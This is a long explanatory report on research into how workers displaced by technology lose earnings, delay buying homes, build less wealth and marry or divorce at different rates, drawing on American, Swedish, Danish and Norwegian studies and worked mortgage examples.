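In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of important patents with descriptions of what people in each occupation do. They used GPT-4 to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine, and counted a patent as labor-saving if it resembled the routine ones. Patents for automated parking payments, for example, match the routine tasks of parking lot attendants. They then followed workers aged 25 to 55 in Social Security earnings records from 1981 to 2016, about 2.8 million yearly observations.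 They compared people of the same age with similar past earnings who differed in how many labor-saving patents had appeared for their occupation and industry.

Workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labor-saving technology earned 2.2% to 2.9% less over the next five years than workers at the median. The loss was similar or somewhat larger over ten years, so the more exposed workers' earnings did not recover. A patent's date only roughly shows when firms start using an invention, and such errors in timing usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

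An average loss of 2% could mean that every worker loses 2%, or that a tenth of them lose 20% and the rest lose nothing, so Kogan and colleagues examined how the losses were distributed. The same increase in exposure raised the chance of losing a job over five years by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. People who lost their jobs had earnings 94 log points lower, a fall of about 61%. Multiplying 1.1% by 94 log points gives about 1 log point, so roughly one extra worker in a hundred bore about half of the total loss.

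That calculation is rough. Earnings records do not show why a job ended, so Kogan and colleagues counted a change of employer as a job loss only if the worker's earnings growth was also in the bottom fifth. Like Quinby and Wettstein's method, this selects people with large losses.

They also found that experienced workers can lose earnings even when their occupation is growing. Technologies that help with non-routine tasks raised total pay in the affected occupations, mainly because employers hired more people. New entrants earned more, probably because they knew the new tools, but existing workers earned 1% to 1.7% less over five years, with older and better-paid workers losing most. Goldman's method identifies affected occupations by falling employment, so it would miss these.

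Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed workers for much longer. They used American records to identify occupations that had lost at least a quarter of their jobs since the mid-1980s, and checked whether technology was a likely cause. They then used Swedish records, which cover the entire population, to find people who worked in those occupations in 1985. They compared each person's total earnings from 1986 to 2013 with those of similar people in other occupations.

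Workers in the declining occupations earned about 5% less in total than people of the same sex, age, education, income and location. When Edin and colleagues compared them with people in similar occupations and industries, the loss was about 2%. Both figures probably overstate the absolute harm, since many workers in the comparison group gained from new technology. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the working time lost and retraining for just under a tenth.

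More than half of the Swedish gap disappeared once the comparison was with people doing similar work. This gives an idea of how much the mix of occupations in Goldman's comparison groups could affect both the 5-point and 10-point gaps.

The Swedish losses were much larger, at 8% to 11%, for people who had been in the bottom third of their occupation's pay range in 1985. If workers could change jobs without difficulty, we would expect the opposite. The best typists would lose most, because they would give up a high wage and would be unlikely to be as good at being cashiers, while a poor typist would give up little. Edin and colleagues' explanation is that able people find a new occupation more quickly, and that the weakest workers may have to move because they lost their jobs, while the strongest can choose when to go.

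### Why the estimates differ

| Study | People followed | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and Rindels | Workers displaced from technology-disrupted occupations | Nearly 10 points less growth over ten years than never-displaced workers, and 5 points less than other displaced workers |
| Bana | Workers displaced by closures and relocations | 9.2% lower weekly earnings when the occupation's growth was about 4 points lower |
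| Kogan and colleagues | Everyone working in an exposed occupation and industry | 2.2% to 2.9% of earnings over five years |
| Edin and colleagues | Everyone in a declining occupation in 1985 | 2% to 5% of earnings over 28 years |

Most of the difference comes from who is in the sample. An occupation can shrink a lot without many layoffs, because older workers retire and employers don't replace them. Edin and colleagues give this as one reason the earnings losses they find are smaller than those in studies of mass layoffs. Another is that a mass layoff can damage a whole town, while job losses among typists are spread across thousands of offices.

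Both kinds of estimate can be right. Suppose one in four workers in an occupation loses a job because the occupation declines. If each of them loses 12% of their earnings and nobody else loses anything, the average loss for the occupation is 3%, well within the Swedish range. The one-in-four figure is hypothetical, as Edin and colleagues did not count layoffs. The smaller figures are therefore the better starting point for a 30-year-old file clerk who still has a job and wants to know how much the decline of filing will reduce their earnings. Goldman's 10-point figure applies only if the clerk is laid off.

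The studies also measure losses differently. Edin and colleagues measured total earnings over 28 years, including years with no work, whereas Goldman compared earnings growth up to the tenth year. A gap that opens slowly is a smaller share of total earnings over the whole period than of earnings in the final year. Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining may have limited the losses there, but an earlier version of the Swedish study found similarly modest losses in the United States, though those estimates were less precise.

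Goldman's figures are low compared with those from other studies that follow only people who lost jobs. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2017) used payroll and unemployment insurance records from Washington State to follow workers displaced during the Great Recession. Five years later, these workers were earning 16% less than similar people who had kept their jobs. That is about three times the shortfall Goldman found after ten years for workers displaced for reasons other than technology, and it is also larger than the shortfall for those displaced by technology. The recession explains some of the difference, and some is probably because Goldman's sample was young.

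## How job loss delays buying a home

The earnings gap in Goldman's study grows slowly, over years of missed raises. A layoff can set back a first home purchase much sooner, because a few months without pay can use up savings for a down payment, damage a credit record or leave a gap in the work history that a lender checks. Losing a job can also make a person less willing to take on a 30-year mortgage.

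Press accounts of the Goldman note do not explain why workers displaced between ages 25 and 35 bought homes later. Other research and current mortgage rules suggest several possible reasons, but no public source shows how much each contributed to Goldman's result.

### Spent savings and slower saving

Most first-time buyers need to save a down payment, the part of the price they pay themselves. In a hypothetical example, a buyer needs $40,000 and saves $4,000 a year, so she can buy after 10 years. She is laid off after five years, with $20,000 saved. For the four months she is out of work, her expenses exceed her unemployment benefits by $2,000 a month, which reduces her savings to $12,000. Her new job pays less, so she can save only $3,400 a year, and the remaining $28,000 takes her about 8.2 years. Not counting the four months out of work, she buys after about 13.2 years instead of 10.

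Two of the 3.2 years of delay come from the spent savings, since $8,000 is two years' saving at her old rate. The other 1.2 years come from slower saving. In general, and again leaving out the time spent out of work,

delay = L/s + R × (1/s′ − 1/s)

where L is the savings spent, s and s′ are the yearly saving before and after the layoff, and R is the amount still to save once the worker is back in a job.

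The second term grows with R, so slower saving matters most to people who are far from their target. Someone who needs only $14,000 and loses the same $8,000 after three years is delayed by about 2.4 years, with about two years due to the spent savings and five months due to slower saving.

The extra month that technology-displaced workers take to find a job costs someone earning $50,000 a year about as much as the buyer in the example saves in a year. Many households don't have enough in the bank to cover an $8,000 shortfall. *Wealth and Consumption After Job Displacement* (Barnette, 2023) studied 5,169 American households from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics and found that the median household had only $5,726 in its checking and savings accounts, in 2017 dollars. A household in that position has to borrow to cover the shortfall, which causes trouble later with the mortgage lender.

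The fall in saving from $4,000 to $3,400 may be too small. It assumes that the buyer cuts her spending to absorb much of the lost pay, and Barnette found little sign that people do this. Households consumed about 2% less after a job loss and 4% less twelve or more years later, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the buyer earned $50,000 and her new job pays 3% less, she loses about $1,200 a year after tax (assuming a 20% tax rate). If she doesn't cut her spending, her saving falls by that full amount to $2,800 a year, and she buys after 15 years.

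Rising house prices lengthen the delay further, because the down payment grows while she saves for it. The next table keeps the other figures in the example the same and assumes that the amount she saves each year never rises and that her savings earn no interest.

| Yearly rise in house prices | Buys without a layoff | Buys after the layoff | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 years | 13.2 years | 3.2 years |
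| 2% | 12.9 years | 18.4 years | 5.5 years |
| 3% | 16.1 years | 30.2 years | 14.1 years |

If prices rise by 3.1% a year, the displaced buyer never reaches her target, though she would have without the layoff. The bottom row is an extreme case, because few people save the same sum for 30 years. If her saving grows with raises and interest, the percentages in the first column represent how much faster house prices grow than her saving. But the earnings loss in Goldman's study consists mainly of missed raises, so house prices are more likely to outpace a displaced worker's saving than anyone else's.

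It is less clear whether lost savings mostly postpone home purchases or prevent them. *Down Payments and the Homeownership Dream* (2020) describes an economic model in which lenders suddenly require larger down payments. Ownership falls at first but gradually returns to about its old level, because people take longer to save and then buy. This is encouraging for displaced workers, who also have more left to save, but many of them have less income too, while the households in the model keep their careers.

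### Mortgage rules on work history

Fannie Mae and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) set many of the rules American lenders follow. Fannie Mae is a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, so they have good reason to make loans it will accept. The FHA, part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against default. FHA loans are popular with first-time buyers because the down payment can be as low as 3.5%.

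Fannie Mae's *Standards for Employment-Related Income* (2026) requires lenders to judge whether a borrower's work over the past two years shows a reliable pattern, but it sets no fixed wait after a layoff. Lenders can accept a shorter history if other factors make up for it. Borrowers with a gap in the past 12 months "may appear to have unstable employment", so the lender must look carefully at whether the current job will last. Frequent job changes are acceptable if the income stays predictable.

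According to Pennymac's *Fannie Mae Income Assessment Policy Updates*, Fannie Mae now requires only the latest annual wage statement and a pay stub from borrowers on fixed base pay, instead of two years of wage statements. This probably helps people whose pay has been steady since a layoff, but lenders still have to examine their work history.

For FHA loans, HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2022-09* (2022) requires a borrower who was out of work for six months or more to have at least six months in the current line of work and a two-year work history before the gap. McLean's *FHA income and employment rules*, a guide that the lender Rocket Mortgage updated in July 2026, still gives the same rule and notes that some lenders are stricter. A worker who is unemployed for seven months must therefore wait at least 13 months after the layoff to get an FHA loan. The rule doesn't apply to a worker who finds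 a job after five months, so the extra month that technology-displaced workers spend looking could push some of them to the six-month threshold.

Under the 2022 letter, lenders must also take extra steps to confirm that a borrower's income is stable if the borrower has changed lines of work. The lender needs either training records showing the borrower is qualified for the new job or documents showing continual increases in income or benefits. A borrower who has gone through occupational downgrading, such as a typist who becomes a cashier on lower pay, may have neither.

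The same letter relaxed the rules for people whose work the pandemic had interrupted, though HUD still treated a change of occupation as a reason for caution. People needed only one month back in their old job or line of work, but still needed six months if they had moved to a different line of work.

These waits usually overlap with the time spent saving. The buyer in the example needs more than eight years to rebuild her down payment, so a six-month employment rule adds nothing to her delay. The rule matters most to people who had the money and were about to buy. A layoff can stop a purchase already under way, because lenders check employment again just before the sale closes.

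These current rules show how a layoff can delay buying a home now, but they do not explain the historical result in Goldman's study, because most of the people in it who lost jobs early in their careers were looking for homes under earlier rules.

### Income and debt limits

Lenders also check a borrower's debt-to-income ratio, which is their monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage payment, divided by their monthly income before tax. Fannie Mae's *Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) sets a maximum of 36% for loans assessed by a person at the lender, or 45% if the borrower has good enough credit and reserves. The limit is 50% for loans assessed by Fannie Mae's automated system. McLean gives the FHA's usual limits as 31% for housing costs and 43% for all debts, with exceptions for borrowers who have other strengths.

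Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year, or $4,167 a month, and pays $300 a month on student and car loans. Under the 36% limit, total debt payments can be at most $1,500 a month, which leaves $1,200 for housing. A 3% pay cut lowers the limit to $1,455 and leaves $1,155 for housing, about 4% less. If the worker also borrowed on credit cards while unemployed and now pays $150 a month on them, more than three times the $45 lost to the pay cut, the amount left for housing falls to $1,005, or 16% less than before the layoff.

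The worker can avoid this delay by buying a cheaper home, if a suitable one is for sale. A partner who also applies for the loan can make up the difference, because Fannie Mae counts every applicant's income.

### Damaged credit

Losing a job can also lead to missed payments and, in the worst cases, bankruptcy. In *The Credit Market Consequences of Job Displacement*, Keys (2018) found that people were more than three times as likely to file for bankruptcy immediately after losing a job as they were before. His data came from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, the family of surveys that Goldman probably used. He also found effects of similar size in county-level data, lasting two to three years.

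Bankruptcy is still rare after a job loss. In an earlier version of the paper, Keys linked every 1,000 job losses in a county to 8 to 11 bankruptcies. Bankruptcy therefore cannot explain much of an average delay in home buying, however badly it affects the people who go through it. He also found that losing a manufacturing job was three times more likely to lead to bankruptcy than losing another kind. He treated manufacturing losses as a stand-in for job losses with more lasting effects. If that is right, workers displaced by technology may also face a higher than average risk.

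Late payments are much more common. In a Redfin survey from March 2026, nearly 20% of workers had recently missed or been late on a rent or mortgage payment, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Job Security Fears Drive More U.S. Workers To Delay Or Cancel Major Purchases* (2026). These people had jobs, so the share among the unemployed is probably higher.

A lower credit score can raise the required down payment. According to McLean, an FHA borrower with a score of 580 or more can put down 3.5%, while one with a score between 500 and 579 must put down 10%. On a $200,000 home, that raises the down payment from $7,000 to $20,000. Saving the extra $13,000 at $3,400 a year takes almost four years. Many lenders refuse borrowers with scores below 580, so some people would do better to spend that time repairing their score.

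### Fear of another layoff

A displaced worker with enough savings and a lender's approval may still decide to wait. In a model by Dunn (1998), an economist at the Federal Reserve, people who see a higher risk of unemployment postpone large purchases and keep more cash, because money tied up in a house is hard to get at quickly during a layoff. In the model, this caution weakens as people grow older and build up retirement savings. Workers displaced between 25 and 35 mostly have little saved, so the effect should be relatively strong for them.

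The best evidence that job insecurity alone can stop people from buying a home comes from France. In 1999, the government raised its tax on firms that laid off older workers, which made younger workers' jobs less secure. Lepinteur, Clark and D'Ambrosio (2024) used a household survey to compare the change in home buying among workers whose jobs the reform had made less secure with the change among other workers. This difference-in-differences method removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally. The less secure workers became significantly less likely to buy a home, and the drop seemed to come more from their own preferences than from a lack of money or credit.

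The French study's design is strong because the workers did not cause the change in their job security. In most studies, people with insecure jobs differ from other people in many ways. However, the French workers faced a higher risk of losing their jobs and had not necessarily lost them. Actual job loss probably adds to the fear and certainly adds financial damage.

Lersch and Dewilde, in *Employment insecurity and first-time homeownership*, found that insecure employment held back first home purchases across 22 European countries, though the strength of the link varied between countries. They followed people from 2007 to 2011, a period that included a severe housing and financial crisis, so the size of the effect may be different in calmer times.

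In *Unemployment risk and the timing of homeownership in Japan*, Naoi and Moriizumi (2011) studied how long households took to buy a home. The usual statistical model assumes that every household will eventually buy. Theirs allowed for households that never buy, and it fitted the data better. A higher risk of unemployment delayed purchases, and the usual model understated this effect. Some of the apparent delay in Goldman's data could likewise come from people who will never own a home.

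In the Redfin survey, 30% of workers said they were delaying a major purchase because of worries about job security, and 7% said they were cancelling one. The survey included only 564 workers, and a major purchase could be a car rather than a home. Some respondents may also not act on the plans they reported.

Workers displaced by technology have some reason to fear losing another job, since Goldman found that their risk of renewed unemployment was higher for ten years. But job insecurity can also be a reason to own, because a fixed-rate mortgage keeps the monthly loan payment the same, while a tenant who loses a job may also face a rent increase. The European and Japanese results suggest that insecure workers usually put off buying.

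### Staying free to move

If an occupation is shrinking, the next good job may be in another city. A tenant can leave when the lease ends, but an owner has to sell the home or rent it out. If buying and then selling a $200,000 home costs 8% of its price in fees and taxes, an owner who sells after a year loses $16,000 unless the price has risen. Someone who expects to move for work within a few years therefore has good reason to keep renting.

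Most of the evidence that owning a home makes people less likely to move comes from people who already own. MBA Newslink's *MBA RIHA Study* summarizes research on older American workers for the mortgage industry's research institute. After losing a job, homeowners were less likely than renters to move and substantially more likely to retire or leave the labor force. The finding about leaving work is weak evidence about first-time buyers, because a 60-year-old who has nearly paid off the house can afford to stop working and a 30-year-old usually can't.

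The Federal Reserve's *Stuck at home?* (2020) analyzes what its subtitle calls the "drag of homeownership on earnings after job separation". In one sample, which begins in 2004, owners were earning about $8,000 less per quarter just after leaving or losing a job, and still about $4,000 less per quarter a year later. Owners tend to earn more than renters, so they would lose more dollars even if owning a home made no difference.

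This research shows that displaced renters might be wise to put off buying so they can stay mobile, but none of it shows that they delay for that reason.

### How thin the direct evidence is

The Goldman note appears to be the only study of when workers displaced by technology buy their first homes. Independent researchers have studied related questions, such as how job loss affects savings and credit and how job insecurity affects first-home purchases.

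Zillow studied another related group, people who started work in a bad year. It used the Current Population Survey to compare homeownership among college graduates from different years, starting two years after graduation. Pro Builder's *Graduating into a recession immediately affects young adults’ homeownership rate* reports that, for the classes of 1976 through 2013, graduating into a recession had an immediate and lasting effect on homeownership.

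Like Goldman's young displaced workers, these graduates fell behind early in their careers, with little saved. But the graduates had not lost a job, so they had no earlier savings to use up during a layoff. Zillow also estimated graduation years by assuming that everyone finished college at 23, which puts some people in the wrong class. A more serious problem is that recessions also change the housing market. Lenders became much stricter after 2008, so the class of 2009 would have found it harder to get a mortgage even with excellent jobs.

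A more direct test would use the same design as the marriage test, but start with people who were renting when they lost their jobs and count how many had bought a home five and ten years later.

### Why buying later slows wealth

When a buyer puts $40,000 of savings into a home, the money becomes $40,000 of home equity, so the purchase itself doesn't make the buyer richer. Home equity is the home's value minus what the buyer still owes on it. The financial advantage of owning grows over the following years as the owner pays down the loan and, in good times, the home's price rises.

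Suppose the buyer in the first example puts her $40,000 down on a $200,000 home and borrows the other $160,000 for 30 years at 6%. Without the layoff, she buys in year 10 and has paid off about $26,000 of the loan by year 20. With the layoff, she buys in year 13.2 and has paid off about $16,000 by year 20. If house prices have not changed, the layoff leaves her about $10,000 poorer in year 20.

Price gains can matter more. If home prices rise 3% a year, a $200,000 home gains about $20,000 in 3.2 years. That is half of her $40,000 down payment, because she gets the gain on the whole house after paying for only a fifth of it. A buyer who is still saving misses this gain and then pays the higher price.

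The same borrowing magnifies an owner's losses when prices fall. A 10% drop also comes to $20,000, which is half of the down payment. Americans born in the early 1980s, the younger of Goldman's two cohorts, reached home-buying age around the housing crash that began in 2006. Someone who planned to buy that year, lost a job and finally bought in 2011 may have benefited from the delay. Goldman's wealth result is an average across buyers in very different markets, so delay wasn't necessarily costly for each of them.

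Renting can also be the better deal when home prices are steady. In the first year of her mortgage, the buyer pays about $9,500 in interest and reduces the loan by only $2,000. She also pays for property tax, insurance and repairs. If a similar home rents for less than the interest and these other costs combined, a tenant could invest the difference and end up with as much wealth or more.

Few displaced workers seem to make up for buying less housing by investing more elsewhere. Barnette found that household wealth was 14% lower after a first job loss than among workers of the same age and similar education, and 18% lower at least 12 years later. Wealth excluding home equity was 16% lower at first and 23% lower in the long run. It should have held up if these households had shifted their savings to other investments. A mortgage makes people save every month without having to decide to, and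 tenants with reduced incomes apparently don't replace that saving.

The same numbers also give reason to doubt the explanation Lichtenberg reports, that later home buying accounts for most of young displaced workers' shortfall in wealth. In Barnette's data, no single kind of wealth accounted for the loss, and delayed home buying cannot explain why people had less in savings and other assets. A simpler explanation is that displaced people save less, which leaves them with less wealth and also makes them buy later. In the first example, the displaced buyer has $29,000 in year 10 instead of $40,000, so she is $11,000 behind before owning a home could have made any difference.

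However, the two studies cover different people. Barnette's households were couples, with a head aged 25 to 60, and he dropped them if they divorced. Many already owned a home, and before the job loss, home equity averaged about $77,000, over a third of their wealth. He also counted people who were fired, who are not usually classed as displaced workers. His data leave out single renters in their late twenties, who have the most to lose from a delayed purchase. For them, housing could well account for a larger share of the wealth gap, as Goldman found.

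Estimates from other samples are somewhat smaller. Barnette cites a Norwegian study in which workers used up 11% to 12% of their wealth in the two to four years after a mass layoff. In another study, older American workers had lost 8% to 13% of theirs seven or more years after a displacement. Barnette attributes the lasting American losses to habit. In a standard model of saving, people cut their spending sharply after a permanent loss of income and gradually rebuild their wealth. When he changed the model so that people found it painful to live on less than they were used to, their wealth stayed low, much as it did in the survey.

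### Losing a home already owned

People can also lose a home they already own after a layoff. The Center for Retirement Research's *Connecting Black Hispanic Layoffs to Retirement Wealth* describes a study by Francis Wong, Kate Pennington and Amir Kermani. They found that Black and Hispanic homeowners were more likely to have a distressed sale in the first months after losing a job, including foreclosures that wiped out their equity. They attribute racial gaps in wealth at retirement to unequal experiences at work, and say the role of unstable employment is underappreciated.

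Foreclosure destroys the equity a family has built in its home and damages its credit. A laid-off renter who delays buying a first home has no home equity to lose.

Delayed purchases and lost homes can look alike in survey data. If Mei and Rindels dated each person's first purchase, a later foreclosure would not affect their housing result. If they instead compared the share of people who owned a home at each age, as they apparently did with marriage, someone who bought at 27 and lost the home at 31 would count as a non-owner at 32. Some of the reported delay would then reflect lost homes. The surveys have enough detail on housing to separate the two, but the press accounts do not show which measure the economists used.

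## How job loss lowers the chance of being married

Goldman found that a smaller share of workers displaced by technology were married. They could be marrying later, never marrying, divorcing more or remarrying less, and press accounts of the study do not show which.

### What a gap in the share married can mean

Suppose that at age 35, 60 of every 100 never-displaced workers are married, compared with 55 of every 100 technology-displaced workers. These numbers are invented because Goldman's are not public. Each of the last three rows in the table changes one thing from the first row, and each ends with 55 married workers out of 100.

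| 100 people at age 35 | Have ever married | Have divorced | Have remarried | Married now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-displaced | 70 | 16 | 6 | 60 |
| Displaced, fewer first marriages so far | 65 | 16 | 6 | 55 |
| Displaced, more divorce | 70 | 21 | 6 | 55 |
| Displaced, less remarriage | 70 | 16 | 1 | 55 |

In the second row, five people who would otherwise have married by 35 have not. The gap at 35 is the same whether the job loss delayed their weddings or prevented them, but it closes by 45 if all five have married by then and stays open if they never marry.

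The gap at later ages would help to distinguish delayed marriage from divorce or never marrying. If everyone in the displaced group married two years late, the share married at 30 would equal the other group's share at 28. If the other group's share rose by 4 percentage points a year in the late twenties and by half a point a year around 40, the gap would be 8 points at 30 but only 1 point at 40. A gap still wide in people's mid-forties would point to divorce or to people who never marry. Lichtenberg does not report how Goldman's gap changed as people got older.

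Couples who live together without marrying also count as unmarried. If job loss leads more couples to do this, the share married falls even if job loss doesn't keep anyone from having a partner.

### Why a job loss might put off a wedding

Many couples want savings, steady work or a home before they marry, and a layoff can set back all of these. The standard they want to reach may also depend on how other people live. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) describes research by Watson and McLanahan, who found that low-income American men were less likely to be married if they lived in a high-income city. Relative income, rather than income itself, accounted for about half of the marriage gap between high- and low-income men. If that is right, missed raises could delay a wedding even for a worker whose pay never falls, because friends who kept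 their jobs are still getting them.

A job loss may also make someone less appealing as a partner. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1973 that couples gain from marriage partly by specializing. If a man can earn $60,000 and a woman $35,000, they may be better off if he does more paid work and she does more at home. If his earning power drops to $38,000, they gain much less from this arrangement. The sociologist William Julius Wilson focused on the man's own income rather than the gap between the partners' earnings. He argued that when blue-collar jobs disappear, too few men have the secure income that women look for in a husband.

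The Institute for Family Studies' *Good Jobs, Strong Families* (2025) proposes that stable work, predictable hours and good benefits, as well as pay, make men more attractive as husbands. If so, occupational downgrading could hurt a worker's marriage prospects even if the new job pays nearly as much.

Couples also have reason to wait because divorce is expensive and it is hard to predict what a recently laid-off 29-year-old will earn in five years. They can move in together, which commits them to less, and marry later if the new job goes well.

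### Why a job loss might end a marriage

In the standard economic model, a couple divorces when the two of them would be better off in total apart than together. In symbols, they divorce if

V(together) < V(him alone) + V(her alone)

where V is how well off they expect to be. A layoff lowers the left side, because the household has less to live on. But it also lowers the right side, because the person who lost the job would have to pay rent alone and might find it harder to remarry. The model therefore does not predict whether job loss leads to more divorces or fewer. Eliason (2004), in *Lost jobs, broken marriages*, draws this conclusion and turns to family stress theory for help.

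That theory treats a layoff as a source of stress whose effect depends on the family's resources and on how the family sees the layoff. Besides income, a job gives people a daily routine, colleagues and self-respect, and the unhappiness of losing these can spread to a husband or wife. Two families that lose the same amount of income may therefore fare very differently.

A layoff can also change what one partner believes about the other. If a company dismisses one of its ten salesmen, his wife may wonder whether he is unreliable, but she would have no reason to if the company had closed and dismissed all ten.

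### Why men and women may differ

Becker argued that marriage depends on the difference between the partners' earnings. Men usually earn more, so if he is right, a man's job loss should discourage marriage by narrowing the difference, and a woman's should encourage it by widening the difference. Wilson's argument is also mainly about men.

Women may also respond differently because they have less time to have children. A 37-year-old woman who has to start a new career may decide to have a child first, and she may marry around the same time.

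Goldman's sample probably included many men and many women, since technology eliminated jobs for typists as well as dockworkers. If job loss makes men less likely to be married and women more likely, the average effect across everyone could be small even if both effects are large.

### Factory decline and young men

The best-known American evidence concerns imports. In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) studied 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work, from 1990 to 2014. They compared what happened to adults aged 18 to 39 in zones with many factories making goods that China began to export, such as furniture, and in zones that made other goods.

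A fall in American demand or a badly run local industry could also have hurt employment and drawn in imports. Autor and colleagues isolated the effect of China's own growth by using its exports to eight other rich countries to predict its exports to the United States. They also split each zone's exposure between industries that employed mostly men and those that employed mostly women.

A typical decade's rise in import competition lowered the share of young women who were married by 0.95 percentage points. The share who had never married rose by 1.16 points, and the share who were widowed, divorced or separated fell by 0.21 points. Marriage declined in places exposed to this competition because fewer people married in the first place. Divorce does not seem to have contributed, though fewer marriages also meant fewer that could end in divorce.

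The results by sex match what Becker's theory predicts. A shock of the same size lowered the share of women who were married by 3.6 percentage points when it fell entirely on men's industries, and raised it by 2.0 points when it fell entirely on women's. The two shocks usually came together, so the overall effect was much smaller than that of the shock to men's jobs alone.

Autor and colleagues estimate that imports from China account for 2.4 percentage points of the 16.7-point decline in marriage among young women between 1990 and 2014, so about six-sevenths of the decline had other causes. They could not tell whether Becker or Wilson was right, because young men in the affected places became worse off both in absolute terms and relative to women.

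These numbers don't apply to individual displaced workers. When a factory closes, a local woman may stay single because there are fewer employed men to choose from, even if neither she nor any man she dates worked there. Some men also leave town. Import competition raised deaths among young men relative to young women, including deaths from drugs and alcohol, and reduced the share of young adults who were men. A study that compares laid-off workers with neighbors who kept their jobs would miss much of this, because the neighbors are looking for partners in the same town.

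### Industrial robots

Anelli and colleagues used a similar design to study how industrial robots affected people aged 16 to 50. They estimated how many robots each commuting zone had from 2005 to 2016, based on its mix of industries. To separate advances in the technology from local conditions, they used the spread of robots in nine European countries.

With 1.9 more robots per 1,000 workers, men's income fell by 5.8%. Women's income fell by 1.6%, which was not statistically significant, and more women entered the labor force. Men therefore became worse off relative to women, as they did in the places hit by imports.

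The effects on family life look large as percentages but are modest in percentage points.

| Share of people aged 16 to 50 | Average | Estimated effect of 1.9 more robots per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 41.2% | 0.4 points lower (about 1%), not significant |
| Divorced | 9.8% | 0.9 points higher (about 9%) |
| Cohabiting | 3.9% | 0.4 points higher (about 10%) |

Nationally, the number of robots per 1,000 workers rose by 1.1 in those years, from 1.3 to 2.4, which is less than the extra 1.9. If the effects are proportional, the national increase would have raised the share of people who were divorced by about half a percentage point.

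The fall in marriage was larger and statistically clearer among women over 30, which could mean that robots affect people who are already established more than those marrying young. Anelli and colleagues could not count weddings or divorces, because the survey did not cover them every year, so they measured the share of people who were currently married or divorced. The rise they found in the divorced share may partly reflect divorced people remarrying more slowly, as in the last row of the invented example.

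The two American studies found opposite effects on cohabitation. Robots seem to have led more couples to live together without marrying, while imports slightly reduced the share of young women living with an unmarried partner. The robot study covers a wider range of ages and a later period, when cohabitation was more common and more widely accepted. Women's job prospects also improved where robots spread, which may have made a less binding arrangement more attractive to them.

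### The Danish exception

Danish women who faced the same kind of import competition became more likely to marry. Keller and Utar (2018), in *Globalization, Gender, and the Family*, followed about 10,000 textile and clothing workers as Europe lifted its limits on Chinese clothing and fabric from 2002. In 1999, roughly half worked for firms that made products protected by those limits. The rest worked for other textile firms, and the two groups were nearly identical in age, pay and number of children.

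Exposed workers lost about 15% of their earlier annual earnings from their original employer, mostly because they lost their jobs there. The initial loss was about the same for men and women. But among workers who were unmarried in 1999, exposed women became more likely to marry over the following years, while exposed men became slightly less likely. The increase was larger among women aged 18 to 39, and larger still among those who had been living without a partner.

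Keller and Utar attribute this to the limited time women have to have children. Women in their late thirties were especially likely to have a baby after the shock, and births tended to come before weddings. Having children and marrying then hurt the women's earnings, which did not recover in the long run as men's did. The researchers repeated the analysis for all Danish private-sector workers and again found that import competition raised women's chance of marrying but had little effect on men's.

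Keller and Utar also estimate, in an early set of slides, that workers who were married in 1999 were about 3 percentage points less likely to divorce if their firm was exposed, a reduction of roughly half the usual rate. The reduction was 8.6 points for women under 40 and was not statistically significant for men.

The Danish study is especially useful here because it follows individual workers, many of them single at the start, and records whether they married, while the American studies of imports and robots compare places. But the Danish study doesn't measure exactly what Goldman measured, because some workers at exposed firms kept their jobs.

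Unemployment benefits and other state payments may explain part of the difference between the countries. In Denmark, they replaced enough of the lost earnings that the average exposed worker's total income did not fall. A single woman with a secure income and up to a year of paid leave can treat a layoff as a good time to start a family. An American typist who lost her job in 1988 usually had much less financial support.

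But generous benefits can't be the whole explanation. Eliason cites a study by Jensen and Smith of Danish couples from 1979 to 1985, when Denmark also had a large welfare state, in which a husband's unemployment raised the risk that the marriage would end. That study looked at people who were out of work, whereas many of the textile workers would have found new jobs quickly, so the higher risk may come from unemployment itself rather than from losing a job.

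### Divorce after layoffs and closures

Research on individual job loss can help test whether losing a job itself causes divorce. An employer who lays off a few people may choose those who drink too much or quarrel with colleagues, and such people may also be harder to live with. Workplace closures, which Bana also used, avoid this problem because everyone loses their job. If divorce also rises after closures, the workers' own faults are unlikely to be the reason.

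*Job Displacement, Disability, and Divorce* (Charles and Stephens, 2004) used American survey data from 1968 to 1993 and found that divorce became more likely after either spouse was laid off, but not after either lost a job in a plant closure. Divorce also did not become more likely after a spouse became disabled, even though disabled workers suffer similar economic losses in the long run.

Charles and Stephens take this as evidence that lost income is not the main reason for the divorces. They argue that a layoff reveals something about the person as a partner, as the dismissed salesman's wife might conclude. But we would expect the same result if she had known about his faults for years and his employer had only just acted on them, in which case the marriage might have ended without the layoff. Either way, the result counts against the claim that every job loss makes a marriage less likely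 to last.

Larger Scandinavian studies found that closures do lead to divorce. Eliason identified every Swedish worker who lost a job in 1987 because a workplace with at least ten employees closed, and linked the married ones to their spouses. He included workers who left early because they saw the closure coming, so that the study would not miss the people with the best alternatives. He then used propensity score matching to pair each displaced worker with someone who kept their job but had a similar chance of losing it, based on recorded characteristics.

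Divorce rose after either spouse lost a job, both soon after the closure and in the longer run. The lasting effect fits slow damage from lower earnings better than it fits a brief crisis. Swedish law makes divorce easy, since one spouse can get one without the other's consent and the longest standard waiting period is six months. In a stricter system, a couple under the same strain might stay legally married even if they separated.

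A Norwegian study, *Plant closure and marital dissolution*, followed more than 80,000 married couples. Marriages in which the husband's workplace closed between 1995 and 2000 were 11% more likely to have ended by 2003 than comparable marriages in which his workplace stayed open. Closures at wives' workplaces had no significant effect. The researchers found no sign that unexpected losses of earnings caused the increase. They suggest that a husband becomes less attractive when he can no longer fill the traditional role of breadwinner.

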